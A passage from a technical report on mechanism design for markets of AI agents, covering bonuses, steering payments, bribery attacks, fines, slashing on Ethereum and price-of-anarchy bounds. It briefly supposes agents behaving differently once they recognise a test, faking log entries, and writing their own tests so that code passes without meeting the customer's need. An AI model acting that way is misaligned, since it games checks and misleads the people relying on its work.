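Raising the bonus from 2.1 to 2.5 adds only 0.36 to what the principal pays when both agents work. If 30 percent of partners are unresponsive, the larger bonus raises the success rate from 34 to 75 percent. If success is worth 20 to the principal, she keeps about 9.3 instead of 4.4.

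The larger bonus preserves agent 2's incentive to work but doesn't change how the unresponsive partners behave. Eliaz's fault-tolerant mechanisms are designed to protect the outcome as well, but only against a limited number of faulty agents. If agent 2 could check which version of agent 1 it was facing, this could replace part of the payment, because a bonus of 2.1 would be enough whenever that version responded to bonuses.

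Newcomers that are still learning have the same effect as unresponsive partners. Suppose each new agent 1 shirks for its first 200 rounds, about as long as learning took in Banerjee and colleagues' simulation, and then works. If owners replace each agent after 600 rounds, at staggered times, one third are still learning at any moment, which is the largest share a bonus of 2.5 can offset. A bonus of 2.1 would be enough only if each agent stayed for about 2,500 rounds.

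A model update is harder to handle because it can change many agents at once. If every agent 1 runs on the same model and an update makes that model ignore bonuses, q jumps from 0 to 1. A bonus of 2.5 or even 4 for agent 2 then gives no protection.

### Steering agents with temporary payments

A designer can pay learning agents to move towards the good equilibrium instead of making it unique from the start. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) studies a mediator who watches agents play and adds payments after each round, but can never fine them.

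In games where everyone moves once, the payment rule gives an agent a small bonus, α, for playing its part of the desired equilibrium. An agent that does so also gets 1 if anyone else doesn't, where 1 is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs in the game. This second payment covers whatever the agent could lose by playing its part when others don't, so playing its part is always better by at least α.

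Every departure lowers an agent's payoff by at least α, so a no-regret learner departs in a shrinking share of rounds, and the payments of 1 become rare too. The mediator can also choose a smaller α for a longer game, so the average payment approaches zero.

The table applies Zhang and colleagues' formula to two agents whose total regret after T rounds is at most the square root of T. The figures are upper limits for each agent.

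| Rounds | Average payment per round | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 5,700 |
| 1 million | 0.18 | 179,000 |
| 100 million | 0.06 | 5.7 million |

The mediator's total payments have to keep growing because agents in a bad equilibrium have no regret either. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which agents return to the bad equilibrium whenever the payments allow it. Preventing this costs the mediator more than 1/2 per round, so a total budget of B covers fewer than 2B such rounds. After that, the agents can play the bad equilibrium forever without violating the no-regret assumption.

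Turnover makes steering more expensive. If owners replace all the agents every 10,000 rounds with new ones that must learn from scratch, the limit on the average payment stays at 0.57, however long the market operates.

The mediator must also know the game and an upper limit on the agents' regret, and must observe their actions. The principal in the two-agent contract cannot observe effort, so she cannot use this rule.

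Steering is even harder in games with several moves. If the mediator sees only the moves agents make, and not what they would have done at points the game never reached, no fixed limit on individual payments is enough for every game. Zhang and colleagues show that steering is still possible, though slower, if the largest payment can grow with the length of play.

Later work relaxes some of these requirements. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), by Brian Hu Zhang, Tao Lin, Yiling Chen and Tuomas Sandholm, the mediator starts without knowing the agents' payoffs, infers them by varying the payments and observing how the agents respond, and then steers the agents. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024), by Jiawei Huang and colleagues, the designer does not know the agents' learning rule. The designer starts with a set of possible rules and adjusts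 the payments while learning more about which one the agents follow from their behaviour. Learning about the agents takes time in both methods, and an update to the agents may make that information out of date.

### Selection by profit

Owners also change the population by keeping agents that earn more and dropping those that earn less. This selection could lead to the unique equilibrium even if no individual agent learns, but only if the difference in earnings is large enough for owners to notice.

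Suppose an owner tests two versions of an agent, one that works and one that shirks, for the same number of rounds. The table shows roughly how long each test must last for the more profitable version to come out ahead 95 percent of the time.

| Agent and partner | Bonus | Average gain from working | Rounds needed for each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, partner shirks | 5.1 | 0.02 | 70,000 |
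| Agent 1, partner shirks | 6 | 0.20 | 970 |
| Agent 2, partner works | 2.1 | 0.05 | 1,600 |
| Agent 2, partner works | 2.5 | 0.25 | 90 |

If both agents start by shirking, the cheapest contract could leave them shirking for a very long time, even though "both work" is the only equilibrium. Bonuses of 6 and 2.5 would raise the expected cost from 6.48 to 7.65 but make better versions of the agents much easier to find.

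Owners may also be misled if they compare agents with different bonuses. Suppose agent 1's bonus is 5.1 and agent 2's is 2.1. If agent 1 shirks and agent 2 works, agent 1 earns 2.04 on average and agent 2 loses 0.16. An owner who copied the higher earner would copy the agent that shirked, although agent 1 would have earned 3.59 by working.

### When to check the guarantee again

The proof holds as long as the agents' objectives, their number and the share of unresponsive agents stay within the assumed limits. A designer therefore needs to recheck it when one of these may have changed, rather than at fixed intervals.

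She can detect gradual changes in the share of unresponsive partners from the success rate. At a bonus of 2.5, the rate falls by half a percentage point for each additional percentage point of unresponsive partners, until it suddenly drops from 73 to 33 percent. A rate of 80 percent would mean that about 20 percent of partners are unresponsive. With 100 projects, she could measure that rate to within about 8 percentage points. At a bonus of 2.1, the drop comes after the rate has fallen only from 90 to 86 percent, so 100 projects would give her little warning.

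The operator should test an updated model before it enters the market. Suppose the operator can see effort during the test and offers the new version of agent 1 its usual bonus. A bonus of 2.1 for agent 2 requires that agent 1 shirk less than 8 percent of the time. If agent 1 works in all of 37 independent trials, the operator can be 95 percent confident that it meets this limit. If agent 2's bonus were 2.5, 8 trials would be enough. But an agent that recognizes the test might behave differently afterwards.

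### Evidence from populations of language models

Experiments with groups of language models suggest that a small part of a population can change how the rest behave. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had models interact in pairs and rewarded them for choosing the same name. The groups settled on shared names without being told which to use. Agents that always chose a different name could overturn the convention if there were enough of them, but the number needed varied widely between models.

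In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested selection among agents that could give up resources to help others. After each generation, the agents that had earned the most survived, and newcomers could draw on their strategies. Under this same selection rule, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up earning much more than groups of GPT-4o agents, and results also varied between runs of the same model.

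Lee's pricing experiments also suggest that testing each model separately is not enough, because mixing models could raise or lower collusion.

These studies used older or low-cost models, and none changed the population under a mechanism with a proven unique equilibrium. A direct test could use the two-agent contract with bonuses of 5.1 and 2.5. Researchers would gradually replace agents in the first position with ones that ignore bonuses, and check whether agents in the second position stop working once the share of replacements passes one third.

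## The cost and credibility of punishments that should never be used

Many mechanisms remove a bad equilibrium by promising a fine or payment that nobody expects to be needed. The fines in the 101-part report, the reward for reporting a partner and most of the payments that steer learning agents work this way. Such a promise costs nothing unless it is triggered, but a mistake can trigger it. Someone must also be able to keep the promise, and the agents must believe it will be kept.

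### Promises that nobody has to keep

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first appeared in 2004) studies an outsider who can influence a game only by promising extra payments for particular outcomes. The agents trust her to pay, but she cannot change the rules, ban any action or fine anyone.

In their example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow server. An agent alone on the fast server gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same server, each gets half of what that server pays a lone agent. To get them to choose different servers, the outsider promises agent 1 an extra 10 if both choose the fast server, and agent 2 an extra 10 if both choose the slow one.

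| Choices | Payoffs to agents 1 and 2 without the promises | Payoffs with the promises |
|---|---|---|
| Both fast | 3 and 3 | 13 and 3 |
| Agent 1 fast, agent 2 slow | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 |
| Agent 1 slow, agent 2 fast | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| Both slow | 2 and 2 | 2 and 12 |

Whatever the other agent does, agent 1's best choice is now the fast server and agent 2's is the slow one. They choose different servers, and the outsider pays nothing.

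Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the price of making a chosen combination of actions dominant is

price = sum over all agents of [the most that agent could gain by deviating alone]

The price of a Nash equilibrium is therefore zero, and any other combination of actions costs something. In the two-agent contract with no bonuses, each agent gains 1 by shirking while its partner works, so the price of making both work is 2, which is what the principal would pay if she could see effort.

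Suppose the principal has offered bonuses of 2.1 each, and a market operator can see from its logs who works. The operator promises 0.6 to any agent that works while its partner shirks. That agent then gets −0.16 + 0.6 = 0.44, compared with 0.42 if it shirked too, so working is dominant. Since both agents then work, the operator pays nothing, and the principal pays 3.78 on average instead of 6.48. But with 1,000 pairs, the operator still needs reserves of 600, because a faulty update could make agent 1 in every pair shirk on the same day.

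The theorem assumes that the outsider sees what the agents do and that they value money. If the agents have private information, she may be unable to get the behavior she wants, however much she offers. In another of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, an agent has two possible types, each with the same two actions, U and D. In one case that the promises must cover, the first type would gain 7 by playing D when the outsider wants U, and the second would gain 1 by playing U when she wants D. She cannot see the type, so she must promise the same amounts to both. The payment for U would have to be at least 7 more than the payment for D and also at least 1 less, which is impossible.

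### The same promise in an attacker's hands

Under the theorem, implementing any equilibrium costs nothing, even a bad one. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes how an attacker could use this against a voting scheme. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together), credits the attack to Andrew Miller.

In the scheme, users vote on whether a statement is true, and everyone who votes with the majority earns P. If all the users expect honesty, they all vote honestly. The attacker promises P + ε, slightly more than P, to anyone who votes for the falsehood, but only if the majority votes for the truth. A dishonest voter now earns P + ε instead of P when the others are honest, and P instead of nothing when they are not. Voting for the falsehood is therefore the dominant strategy, so everyone does it and the attacker pays nothing.

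The attacker still has to convince the voters that it could pay. With 1,000 voters, a reward of 1 and an ε of 0.01, it needs about 504, because up to 499 people could vote for the falsehood and still lose. Buterin favours a defence that he attributes to Paul Sztorc, in which voters pay deposits and those in the minority lose more when the vote is closer. If each minority voter stood to lose a deposit of 100, the attacker would need about 50,400. A successful attack would still be free, so the deposits only limit who can attempt one.

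Buterin also considered having the voters split their votes so that the group collects both the ordinary reward and the bribe. This fails because each voter does better by moving entirely to the bribed side. A later forum post, *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, suggests that even the basic voting game may be somewhat resistant to the attack.

Bitcoin has a similar weakness in theory. Its miners, the computers that compete to add records, earned 25 bitcoins at the time if they worked on the branch of the ledger that won, so a promise of 25.01 for working on the losing branch should have attracted them all. Buterin acknowledged that the system had survived anyway, perhaps because enough miners were altruistic. Researchers have since made bribery easier to carry out. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working code for three kinds of bribe on Ethereum.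 One pays validators, the computers that vote on Ethereum's records, to leave. The best bribe for that attack costs 9.23 ether per validator, or about $34,000.

These attacks are an argument for unique implementation, because an attacker must pay to get a bad outcome that is not an equilibrium. But the cheapest unique contract gives very little protection. Suppose an attacker can see the agents' effort and wants both to shirk. By Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula, the price is zero when the bonuses are 2.1 each, because "both shirk" is then an equilibrium. When the bonuses are 5.1 and 2.1, only agent 1 would gain by deviating from "both shirk", and its gain would be 0.02. The attacker can make shirking dominant for both agents by paying slightly more than 0.02 per project and making some promises that it never has to keep.

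The principal pays an extra 2.7 for uniqueness, but the attacker can undo that uniqueness for less than one percent of that amount. Adding 1 to agent 1's bonus costs the principal 0.9 and raises the amount the attacker must pay by 0.2. If a competitor would pay up to 1 to make the project fail, agent 1's bonus has to be at least 10, which raises the principal's expected payment to about 10.9.

### What a fine costs honest agents

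A fine is free only if it never falls on an honest agent. Suppose an agent gains 1 by cheating on a task. A monitor catches 10 percent of cheats but also wrongly accuses 2 percent of honest agents. If the fine is F, a cheat's average gain is 1 − 0.10 × F, and an honest agent's average loss is 0.02 × F. Honesty is at least as good as cheating if

F ≥ 1 / (0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5

At that fine, an honest agent loses 0.25 per task. The table shows how the result depends on the monitor.

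| Cheats caught | Honest agents wrongly fined | Smallest fine that deters cheating | Honest agent's average loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 2% | 12.5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 5% | 20 | 1 |
| 10% | 9% | 100 | 9 |
| 50% | 2% | 2.1 | 0.04 |

Better monitoring, which AI might provide, helps honest agents far more than larger fines do. In a research thesis for the British funding agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) expects AI agents to make it cheap to negotiate agreements and verify that others have kept them.

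Over 100 tasks, an honest agent facing a fine of 12.5 has an 87 percent chance of being wrongly fined at least once, and loses 25 on average. If its tasks earn less than 0.25 each, its owner will withdraw it. The operator could return the money by paying every agent 0.25 per task, but an operator that collects fines also profits from false accusations. Destroying the fines would remove that incentive, but the operator would then have no fine money to return.

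The operator also has to be able to collect the penalty. It can require each agent to post a bond of 12.5 in advance, which is 12.5 times the gain from cheating. An agent with 20 tasks open at once might need to post 250. Large companies could afford this more easily than small ones, so a market with high bonds may have few participants.

Nobody can make an agent pay more than it or its owner has at stake, a problem economists call limited liability. If the stake is only 5, a fine deters cheating only if the monitor catches at least 22 percent of cheats. If it catches fewer, the operator can hold back the agent's fee and confiscate it along with the bond. For a task on which cheating gains 1, the fee would have to be at least 7.5. Limited liability also makes the two-agent contract expensive, because the principal can punish failure only by withholding bonuses.

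The agent must also care about the loss. If its instructions are to finish the task and do not mention its owner's money, a fine of 12,500 will deter it no more than one of 12.5. Its owner may notice the fines and change the instructions, but that takes time. If the agent gives its owner's money half the weight it gives its own gain from cheating, the smallest effective fine doubles to 25, and the loss to honest agents also doubles.

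Some punishments also hurt people outside the dispute. Suppose an operator threatens to cancel a shipment whenever the buyer's agent and the seller's agent disagree about its contents. Customers waiting for the shipment value it at 50, and the agents disagree by mistake 2 percent of the time. The customers lose 1 per shipment on average, even if neither agent ever lies. Neither agent counts this loss when it decides what to report, so the designer has to account for it.

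### Whether the parties would let the punishment happen

Even when an agent can afford a punishment, the parties may prefer to cancel it. Suppose a buyer's agent has placed 10 in escrow with a neutral holder to pay for some work. If the buyer and seller disagree about whether the work is good, the holder destroys the money and charges the buyer a small fine. A buyer that lies about good work still loses the 10 and also pays the fine, so it should tell the truth. But after a disagreement, both agents would rather split the 10 than have it destroyed, and a buyer that expects to get 5 back will lie.

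Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, studied which goals a designer can achieve when the parties can replace a bad outcome with one they both prefer. In their example, the goal is for agent 2 to choose outcome *a* in one state and *b* in another. In the first state, both agents prefer *a* and a third outcome, *c*, to *b*. If they would replace *b* with *a*, letting agent 2 choose still works. But if they would replace *b* with *c*, which agent 2 likes best, agent 2 chooses *b* to get *c*, and no mechanism can achieve the goal. The designer therefore has to know how the agents would bargain as well as what they want.

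Maskin and Moore suggest random punishments as a partial remedy. If a lottery picks among outcomes that the agents cannot jointly improve on, they have nothing to renegotiate after the draw. The prospect of the lottery still deters agents that dislike risk, but it would do less to deter software that maximizes average profit.

Courts do not solve the problem either, because they do not usually interfere when both parties agree to replace a contract, as Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) note in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*. Maskin and Moore disagreed about how serious this is. In separate work with other economists, one argued that fully rational parties should be able to commit themselves not to renegotiate, and the other disputed it.

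Code can provide that commitment. If a program destroys the escrow money as soon as the reports differ, and nobody can alter the program, the agents have no time to bargain after reporting. But they can still bargain beforehand. The buyer could threaten to lie unless the seller returns 5. Lying would cost the seller 10 and the buyer only the small fine. Subgame perfection rules out the threat because the buyer would still lose money by carrying it out. But if the seller can read the buyer's code and see that it always lies after a refusal, the threat is credible.

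Extortionists can therefore commit through code, as designers can. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) describes a similar danger. Someone who steals a validator's signing key can threaten to break the rules in the validator's name, which would leave the owner with the penalty.

### Slashing on blockchains

Some blockchains already use automatic penalties. On Ethereum, each validator puts down a deposit, or stake. If a validator breaks certain rules, such as by signing two different blocks of records for the same time slot, the protocol "slashes" it, taking some or all of its stake and removing it as a validator.

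The evidence is unusually good because, as *Too Late to Slash* (2026) explains, two conflicting signatures are enough to prove the offence on most blockchains. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) gives the formal standard. If validators finalize conflicting records, the proof must identify at least a set number of offenders and almost never identify an honest validator. In the fine calculation, this means the monitor catches nearly every cheat and makes almost no false accusations, so the fine need only be slightly larger than the gain.

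Slashing also makes bribery more expensive, because a bribed validator loses its stake if the attack fails. But *STAKESURE* (2024) mainly analyses offences such as double signing. When a blockchain stops processing transactions, no protocol can prove who is to blame.

Validators have rarely broken the rules. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counts 248 slashings from the launch of Ethereum's proof-of-stake chain to 15 May 2023, 230 for conflicting votes and 18 for conflicting blocks. More recent, undated figures from Rated, which tracks validators, total 573 slashings. Two large operators, Kraken and Bitcoin Suisse, account for 207 of these.

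Most of the penalties seem to have fallen on operators who made mistakes. According to Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking*, the usual cause is running the same validator key in two places, and most penalties have been around 1 ether. Consensys sells staking services, but accounts of a later incident fit its description. On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed one validator and, about an hour and a half later, another 39. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) attributes the slashings to errors in handling keys outside its protocol, and EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also attributes them to operators, not software. One validator lost 0.3 ether, then worth about $1,300, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*.

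Two signatures show who broke the rule but not why. An operator who accidentally runs a backup computer counts as dishonest under the formal definition, even though most people would call the operator honest. The small number of slashings could mean that deterrence works, but it could also mean that hardly anyone wanted to attack.

Ethereum penalizes isolated mistakes lightly by making part of the penalty depend on how many other validators it has slashed recently. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* notes that this part can be close to zero when few others have been slashed. This system suits independent operators but would be harsh on AI agents that share a model, because a faulty update could make thousands of them break a rule at once, which would look like a coordinated attack.

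Slashing can also punish people who broke no rule. On Polkadot, another blockchain, nominators lend their stake to validators they choose. Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes* says that when a validator breaks the rules, it and its nominators lose between 0.01 and 100 percent of their stake, though it also mentions 2026 reforms concerning nominators. The risk of loss gives nominators a reason to choose carefully, but they do not control what the validator does.

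An attacker can also exploit penalties to drive out competitors. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) considers attackers who accept losses to cut honest validators' income until some leave. In the calculation of the fine, suppose an attacker triggers enough false alarms to raise the share of honest agents wrongly fined from 2 to 4 percent. At a fine of 12.5, an honest agent's loss doubles to 0.50 per task. That fine also no longer deters cheating, because deterrence now requires a fine of at least 16.7.

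### Destroying a disputed payment

Slashing requires proof of an offence. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden propose mechanisms that penalize disagreement instead, so nobody has to prove who lied.

In *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes*, Gans and Holden (2022) begin with the biblical story in which King Solomon threatens to cut a baby in two to find out which of two women is its mother. They object to threats that no ruler would carry out, such as killing an innocent child, and to mechanisms that depend on very large fines.

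They apply their solution to front-running on blockchains. An agent completes a job and sends proof to the network to claim its payment. Before the network records the claim, a bot copies the proof, substitutes its own address and pays a higher fee to go first. Gans and Holden's mechanism works as follows:

1. After the first claim, the contract waits for a set time, which was 60 seconds in their implementation.
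2. If there is only one claim, the contract pays it.
3. If there are two, the contract picks one claimant and lets it withdraw. If it does, the other claimant gets the money.
4. If it refuses, the contract destroys the money.

The rightful claimant would rather see the money destroyed than let the bot have it, so the claimant never withdraws its claim. The bot would pay a fee and get nothing, so it doesn't make a claim. In the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, only the agent that did the work makes a claim. Gans and Holden coded such contracts and tried them on Ethereum.

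They acknowledge that the mechanism depends on the rightful claim arriving in time. Suppose the payment is 100 and the fee for making a claim is 0.1. A bot that files a claim profits on average if the rightful claim is missing more than one time in a thousand. They also mention attackers who only want to destroy the money. With these amounts, a malicious competitor could deprive a worker of 100 by spending little more than 0.1.

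Gans and Holden (2022), in *Mechanism Design Approaches to Blockchain Consensus*, use the same idea to decide which records to add to a blockchain. The protocol randomly picks a proposer and a confirmer, and each reports the next block. If the reports match, the block goes on the chain and the proposer earns a reward, R. If they differ, both pay a fine, F, and the proposer reports again. If the second report matches the confirmer's, the proposer earns R and the confirmer gets its fine back. Every node can see the true block, but none can guess which false block another might choose, so reporting the true block is the only subgame-perfect outcome, however small the fine.

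An honest proposer can still lose its fine if paired with a faulty confirmer, because it cannot predict the false report. Gans and Holden admit this seems harsh, but argue that a rational confirmer would never cause it.

The fine can be tiny only if the nodes act separately. Suppose a group controls a share s of the nodes and would gain θ from a particular false block. Once one of its nodes is the proposer, it will attack if

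s > (R + F) / (R + θ + F)

If R is 1, θ is 10 and the fine is close to zero, a group with more than about 9 percent of the nodes will attack. With a fine of 10, the threshold is 52 percent. If nodes must report before they know their roles, these thresholds rise to 30 and 72 percent. In a market where one owner can run many agents, the operator therefore needs either substantial deposits or a reliable way to tell which agents have the same owner.

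### What agent protocols provide

Early protocols for AI agents focused more on identity and records than on deposits. ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for agents on Ethereum, describes registries for agents' identities, feedback about them, and independent checks of their work. It leaves payments, and penalties for careless checkers, to other systems. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced the same year, uses digitally signed mandates to record what a person has authorized an agent to buy.

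A signed mandate makes some disputes easier to settle, such as whether an agent spent 200 when its owner had allowed only 100. It cannot show whether a seller's agent did careless work, and it does not ensure that anyone can pay a fine.

### Free punishments in training

Many of these costs disappear during training, where Bergemann and colleagues treat rewards as free and unbounded. A developer could set the fine at 12.5 or 12.5 million without requiring a bond, and the agent could not renegotiate it or go bankrupt.

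False accusations still limit how large the penalty should be. Suppose an honest agent earns 1 for a task, and the monitor again wrongly accuses it 2 percent of the time. At a penalty of 12.5, honest work earns 0.75 on average. At any penalty above 50, the average is negative, so an agent that can refuse tasks for a reward of zero would learn to refuse them all. The developer could also penalize refusals, but would then have to distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones.

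An agent that understands a threat can respond to it without ever being punished, but reinforcement learning makes an action less likely after the agent has tried it and received a low reward. If the agent never tries a way of cheating during training, even an infinite penalty for it may have no effect. The developer therefore has to provoke the bad behaviour in training and hope that the agent also learns to avoid it in situations she did not think of.

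The main limit is that developers can set these rewards only for their own agents. A market operator that deals with other people's agents can come closest to an infinite penalty by making an action impossible. Bergemann and colleagues represent a ban by giving forbidden actions a reward of minus infinity. An operator can block a payment above an agent's spending limit without a bond or a court, but it cannot stop an agent from shirking or lying about the quality of its work.

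## Which results remain usable, and in which settings

Few agent markets will satisfy every assumption behind unique implementation, but some guarantees depend on only one or two of them. A designer who can observe the agents' actions needs the fewest assumptions.

### Paying for work that the principal can see

In the two-agent contract, if a log records which agents worked, the principal can pay 1.01 to each agent that works and nothing to any that shirks. Working is then each agent's dominant strategy, and the principal pays a total of 2.02 instead of about 6.3.

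Tsvetkov and Novikov proved a general version of this in 2000. The designer picks an action for each agent, covers the agent's cost plus a small bonus if the agent takes it, and pays nothing otherwise. The chosen actions are then dominant and form the only equilibrium.

The payment has to vary with the agent's cost, which may depend on what its partner does. Suppose working costs an agent 1 if its partner works, but 3 if it has to make up for a partner that shirks. At a flat payment of 1.1, "both shirk" is an equilibrium again. If the principal promises each agent 1.1 for working when its partner works and 3.1 for working when its partner shirks, working is dominant, and the principal still pays only 2.2 in total. Novikov cites a result by Goubko that payments of this kind also withstand side contracts, because no group of agents can gain by abandoning the plan together.

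Paying for logged work also removes the need for unequal pay. In *Incentives and Discrimination*, Winter proved that when the principal sees only joint success, the cheapest guaranteed contract must pay every agent a different amount if and only if each extra worker adds more to the chance of success than the one before. In the extreme case where the project succeeds only if both agents work, an agent working alone adds nothing, so no success bonus, however large, can rule out both agents shirking. Paying for logged work still costs about 2 in that case.

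Protection against bribery is also cheaper when the principal pays for logged work. Each extra unit she pays this way raises the cost of bribing both agents to shirk by one unit, while an extra unit spent on agent 1's success bonus raises it by only about 0.22.

All of this depends on whether the log records the work that matters. Suppose real work costs an agent 1, faking a log entry costs 0.1, and a check rejects a share q of the fakes but accepts all real work. At a payment of w, working earns w − 1 and faking earns (1 − q) × w − 0.1, so working is better only if w exceeds 0.9/q. If the check catches 90 percent of fakes, a payment just above 1 is still enough. If it catches 50 percent, the principal must pay each agent more than 1.8. If it catches less than about 29 percent, paying for logged work costs more than paying the success bonuses.

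The operator's own servers should keep the log, and any test of the result must measure what the principal wants. Code that passes its tests may still not do what the customer wants, especially if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests.

### Truthful rules with untruthful equilibria

A strategy-proof rule makes truth-telling a dominant strategy, but a lie may serve an agent equally well. An agent whose report doesn't affect its own result can therefore lie without making itself worse off, and its lie may take away the other agents' reason to be honest.

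The uniform rule, which Novikov discusses, shares this weakness with auctions. It divides a fixed amount among agents that each have an ideal share. If they request too much in total, each gets its request up to a common cap. If they request too little, each gets at least a common minimum, so that nothing is left over. Yves Sprumont proved in 1991 that only this rule is strategy-proof and efficient and treats all agents alike.

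Suppose two agents share 10 hours of computing time, and their ideal amounts are 4 hours for agent 1 and 8 for agent 2. If both report these amounts truthfully, they get 4 and 6. But if both request 5, each gets 5, and neither can change this alone. If agent 1 requests less, the rule still gives it the unclaimed hours, and if agent 2 requests more, the cap keeps it at 5. Both requesting 5 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although both agents would prefer the truthful result.

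The operator can remove the bad equilibrium by leaving unclaimed hours idle. Agent 1 can then always get exactly 4 hours by requesting 4, which leaves 6 for agent 2.

An occasional random bid can likewise remove the second-price auction's bad equilibrium, in which B bids 100 and A bids 0 for an item worth 8 to B and 10 to A. Suppose the operator adds a bid drawn at random from 0 to 100 in one auction out of a hundred. Bidding 100 instead of 8 now costs B about 0.42 per auction on average, because B sometimes wins at a price far above 8. B therefore prefers to bid 8, and A can win by bidding 10. In every remaining equilibrium, A wins unless the random bid does, which leaves the item unsold in about 0.9 percent of auctions.

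Economists call a rule securely implementable if truth-telling is a dominant strategy and every Nash equilibrium gives the right outcome. Novikov describes this as a substantially stronger requirement than strategy-proofness, so even a well-known strategy-proof rule may not meet it.

### How much the worst equilibrium can lose

A designer who cannot remove every bad equilibrium may still limit the harm they cause. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) defines the price of anarchy as the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. When agents earn payoffs instead of bearing costs, researchers often state it as the worst equilibrium's share of the highest possible total value.

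In the earlier example with two servers and no charge, the average wait was 10 minutes instead of 7.5, so the price of anarchy was about 1.33, even though that game has only one equilibrium.

Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, give a short proof for first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Let v be the highest value that any bidder places on the item, and p the winning bid in equilibrium. The bidder with value v could bid v/2 instead. If that bid won, the bidder would earn v/2. If it lost, p would have to be at least v/2. In both cases the bidder gets at least v/2 − p, so it must earn at least that much in equilibrium. No other bidder earns less than zero, and the seller receives p. Adding these together gives

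total value ≥ (v/2 − p) + p = v/2

The item therefore goes to someone who values it at least half as much as the highest-value bidder does. By the same argument, this guarantee holds on average when bidders randomize or do not know each other's values. Choosing a better alternative bid in the argument raises the guarantee from 50 to about 63 percent.

The second-price auction has no such guarantee. If the item is worth 10 to A and 1 to B, the same bad equilibrium gives it to B and achieves only 10 percent of the possible value.

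The proof for first-price auctions uses equilibrium only once, to show that a bidder does at least as well as it would by bidding half its value. A no-regret learner also meets this condition on average over time, so the guarantee covers learners whose bids never converge.

Roughgarden calls proofs of this kind smoothness arguments. Let C be the current total cost and C* the lowest possible. For each agent, calculate what it would pay if it alone switched to its part of the best outcome. A game is smooth, with constants λ and μ (where μ is less than 1), if from every starting point

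sum of the agents' costs after switching alone ≤ λ × C* + μ × C

In equilibrium, no agent would lower its cost by switching, so the sum on the left is at least C. It follows that

C ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C*

*Learning in Games* (2016) gives λ = 1 and μ = 1/4 when each agent is a negligible share of the traffic. If delays rise linearly, the limit is 4/3, which the two-server example reaches. With fewer agents, each large enough to affect delays, the limit rises to 5/2.

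These bounds require little knowledge of what the agents want. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) extends them to agents whose private values change at random in every round. *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population* (Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) shows that the bounds can also hold when each agent has a fixed probability of being replaced after every round by a newcomer of any kind. In auctions where each bidder wants one item, the agents still achieve roughly a quarter of the best possible value. The turnover rate this allows depends on the range of the bidders' values but not on the number of bidders or items.

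That result requires agents to have low regret over every stretch of time, not just over the whole time since they started, so they cannot rely too heavily on old experience. It also requires a nearly optimal allocation that changes little for each agent as others come and go.

Complements are the main weakness. The 63 percent guarantee still holds when a seller auctions many items separately and each item is worth less to a bidder who already has others. If some bidders need several items together, Roughgarden and colleagues report that an equilibrium may achieve less than 1 percent of the possible value. The two-agent contract has the same problem. If success is worth 20 and the bonuses are 2.1 each, the total value after the cost of effort is 16 when both agents work and 4 when both shirk.

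The bounds also do not specify how the agents and the seller divide the value. Half the possible value may be far too little when failure is dangerous.

### Contracts that limit every equilibrium

Similar guarantees exist when agents' effort is hidden. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who pays each agent a share of the reward for success. Each agent can choose among several tasks, and a task adds less to the chance of success when the agents are already doing more of the other tasks.

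If each agent has only one task, this assumption prevents the kind of bad equilibrium found in the two-agent contract, but it doesn't if an agent has several tasks. In one example, success is worth 1. Agent 1 can do one task at a cost of 0.1, a more demanding one at a cost of 0.24, or both. Agent 2 has one task that costs almost nothing. The project always succeeds if agent 1 does the demanding task and agent 2 does its own. The best contract pays agent 1 just over 32 percent of the reward and agent 2 a tiny share, which leaves the principal about 0.68.

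Their numbers also allow a worse equilibrium, in which agent 1 does only the cheap task, agent 2 does nothing, and the project succeeds 44 percent of the time. Agent 2's task would then add only half as much to the chance of success as before, so agent 2's tiny share would no longer cover the task's cost.

Dütting and colleagues prove that if the principal slightly more than doubles every agent's share, each equilibrium has at least half the original chance of success. For example, when each agent has one task, an agent that would have worked for its old share refuses twice that share only if its work now adds less than half as much to the chance of success as it did before. Because of diminishing returns, the agents that refuse could together add at most half the original chance of success.

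In the example, doubling both shares leaves only the good equilibrium but lowers the principal's payoff to about 0.36. Raising only agent 2's tiny share, to slightly more than double, would also remove the bad equilibrium and would barely reduce the principal's payoff. A designer who can work through a small game should therefore do so before using the general method.

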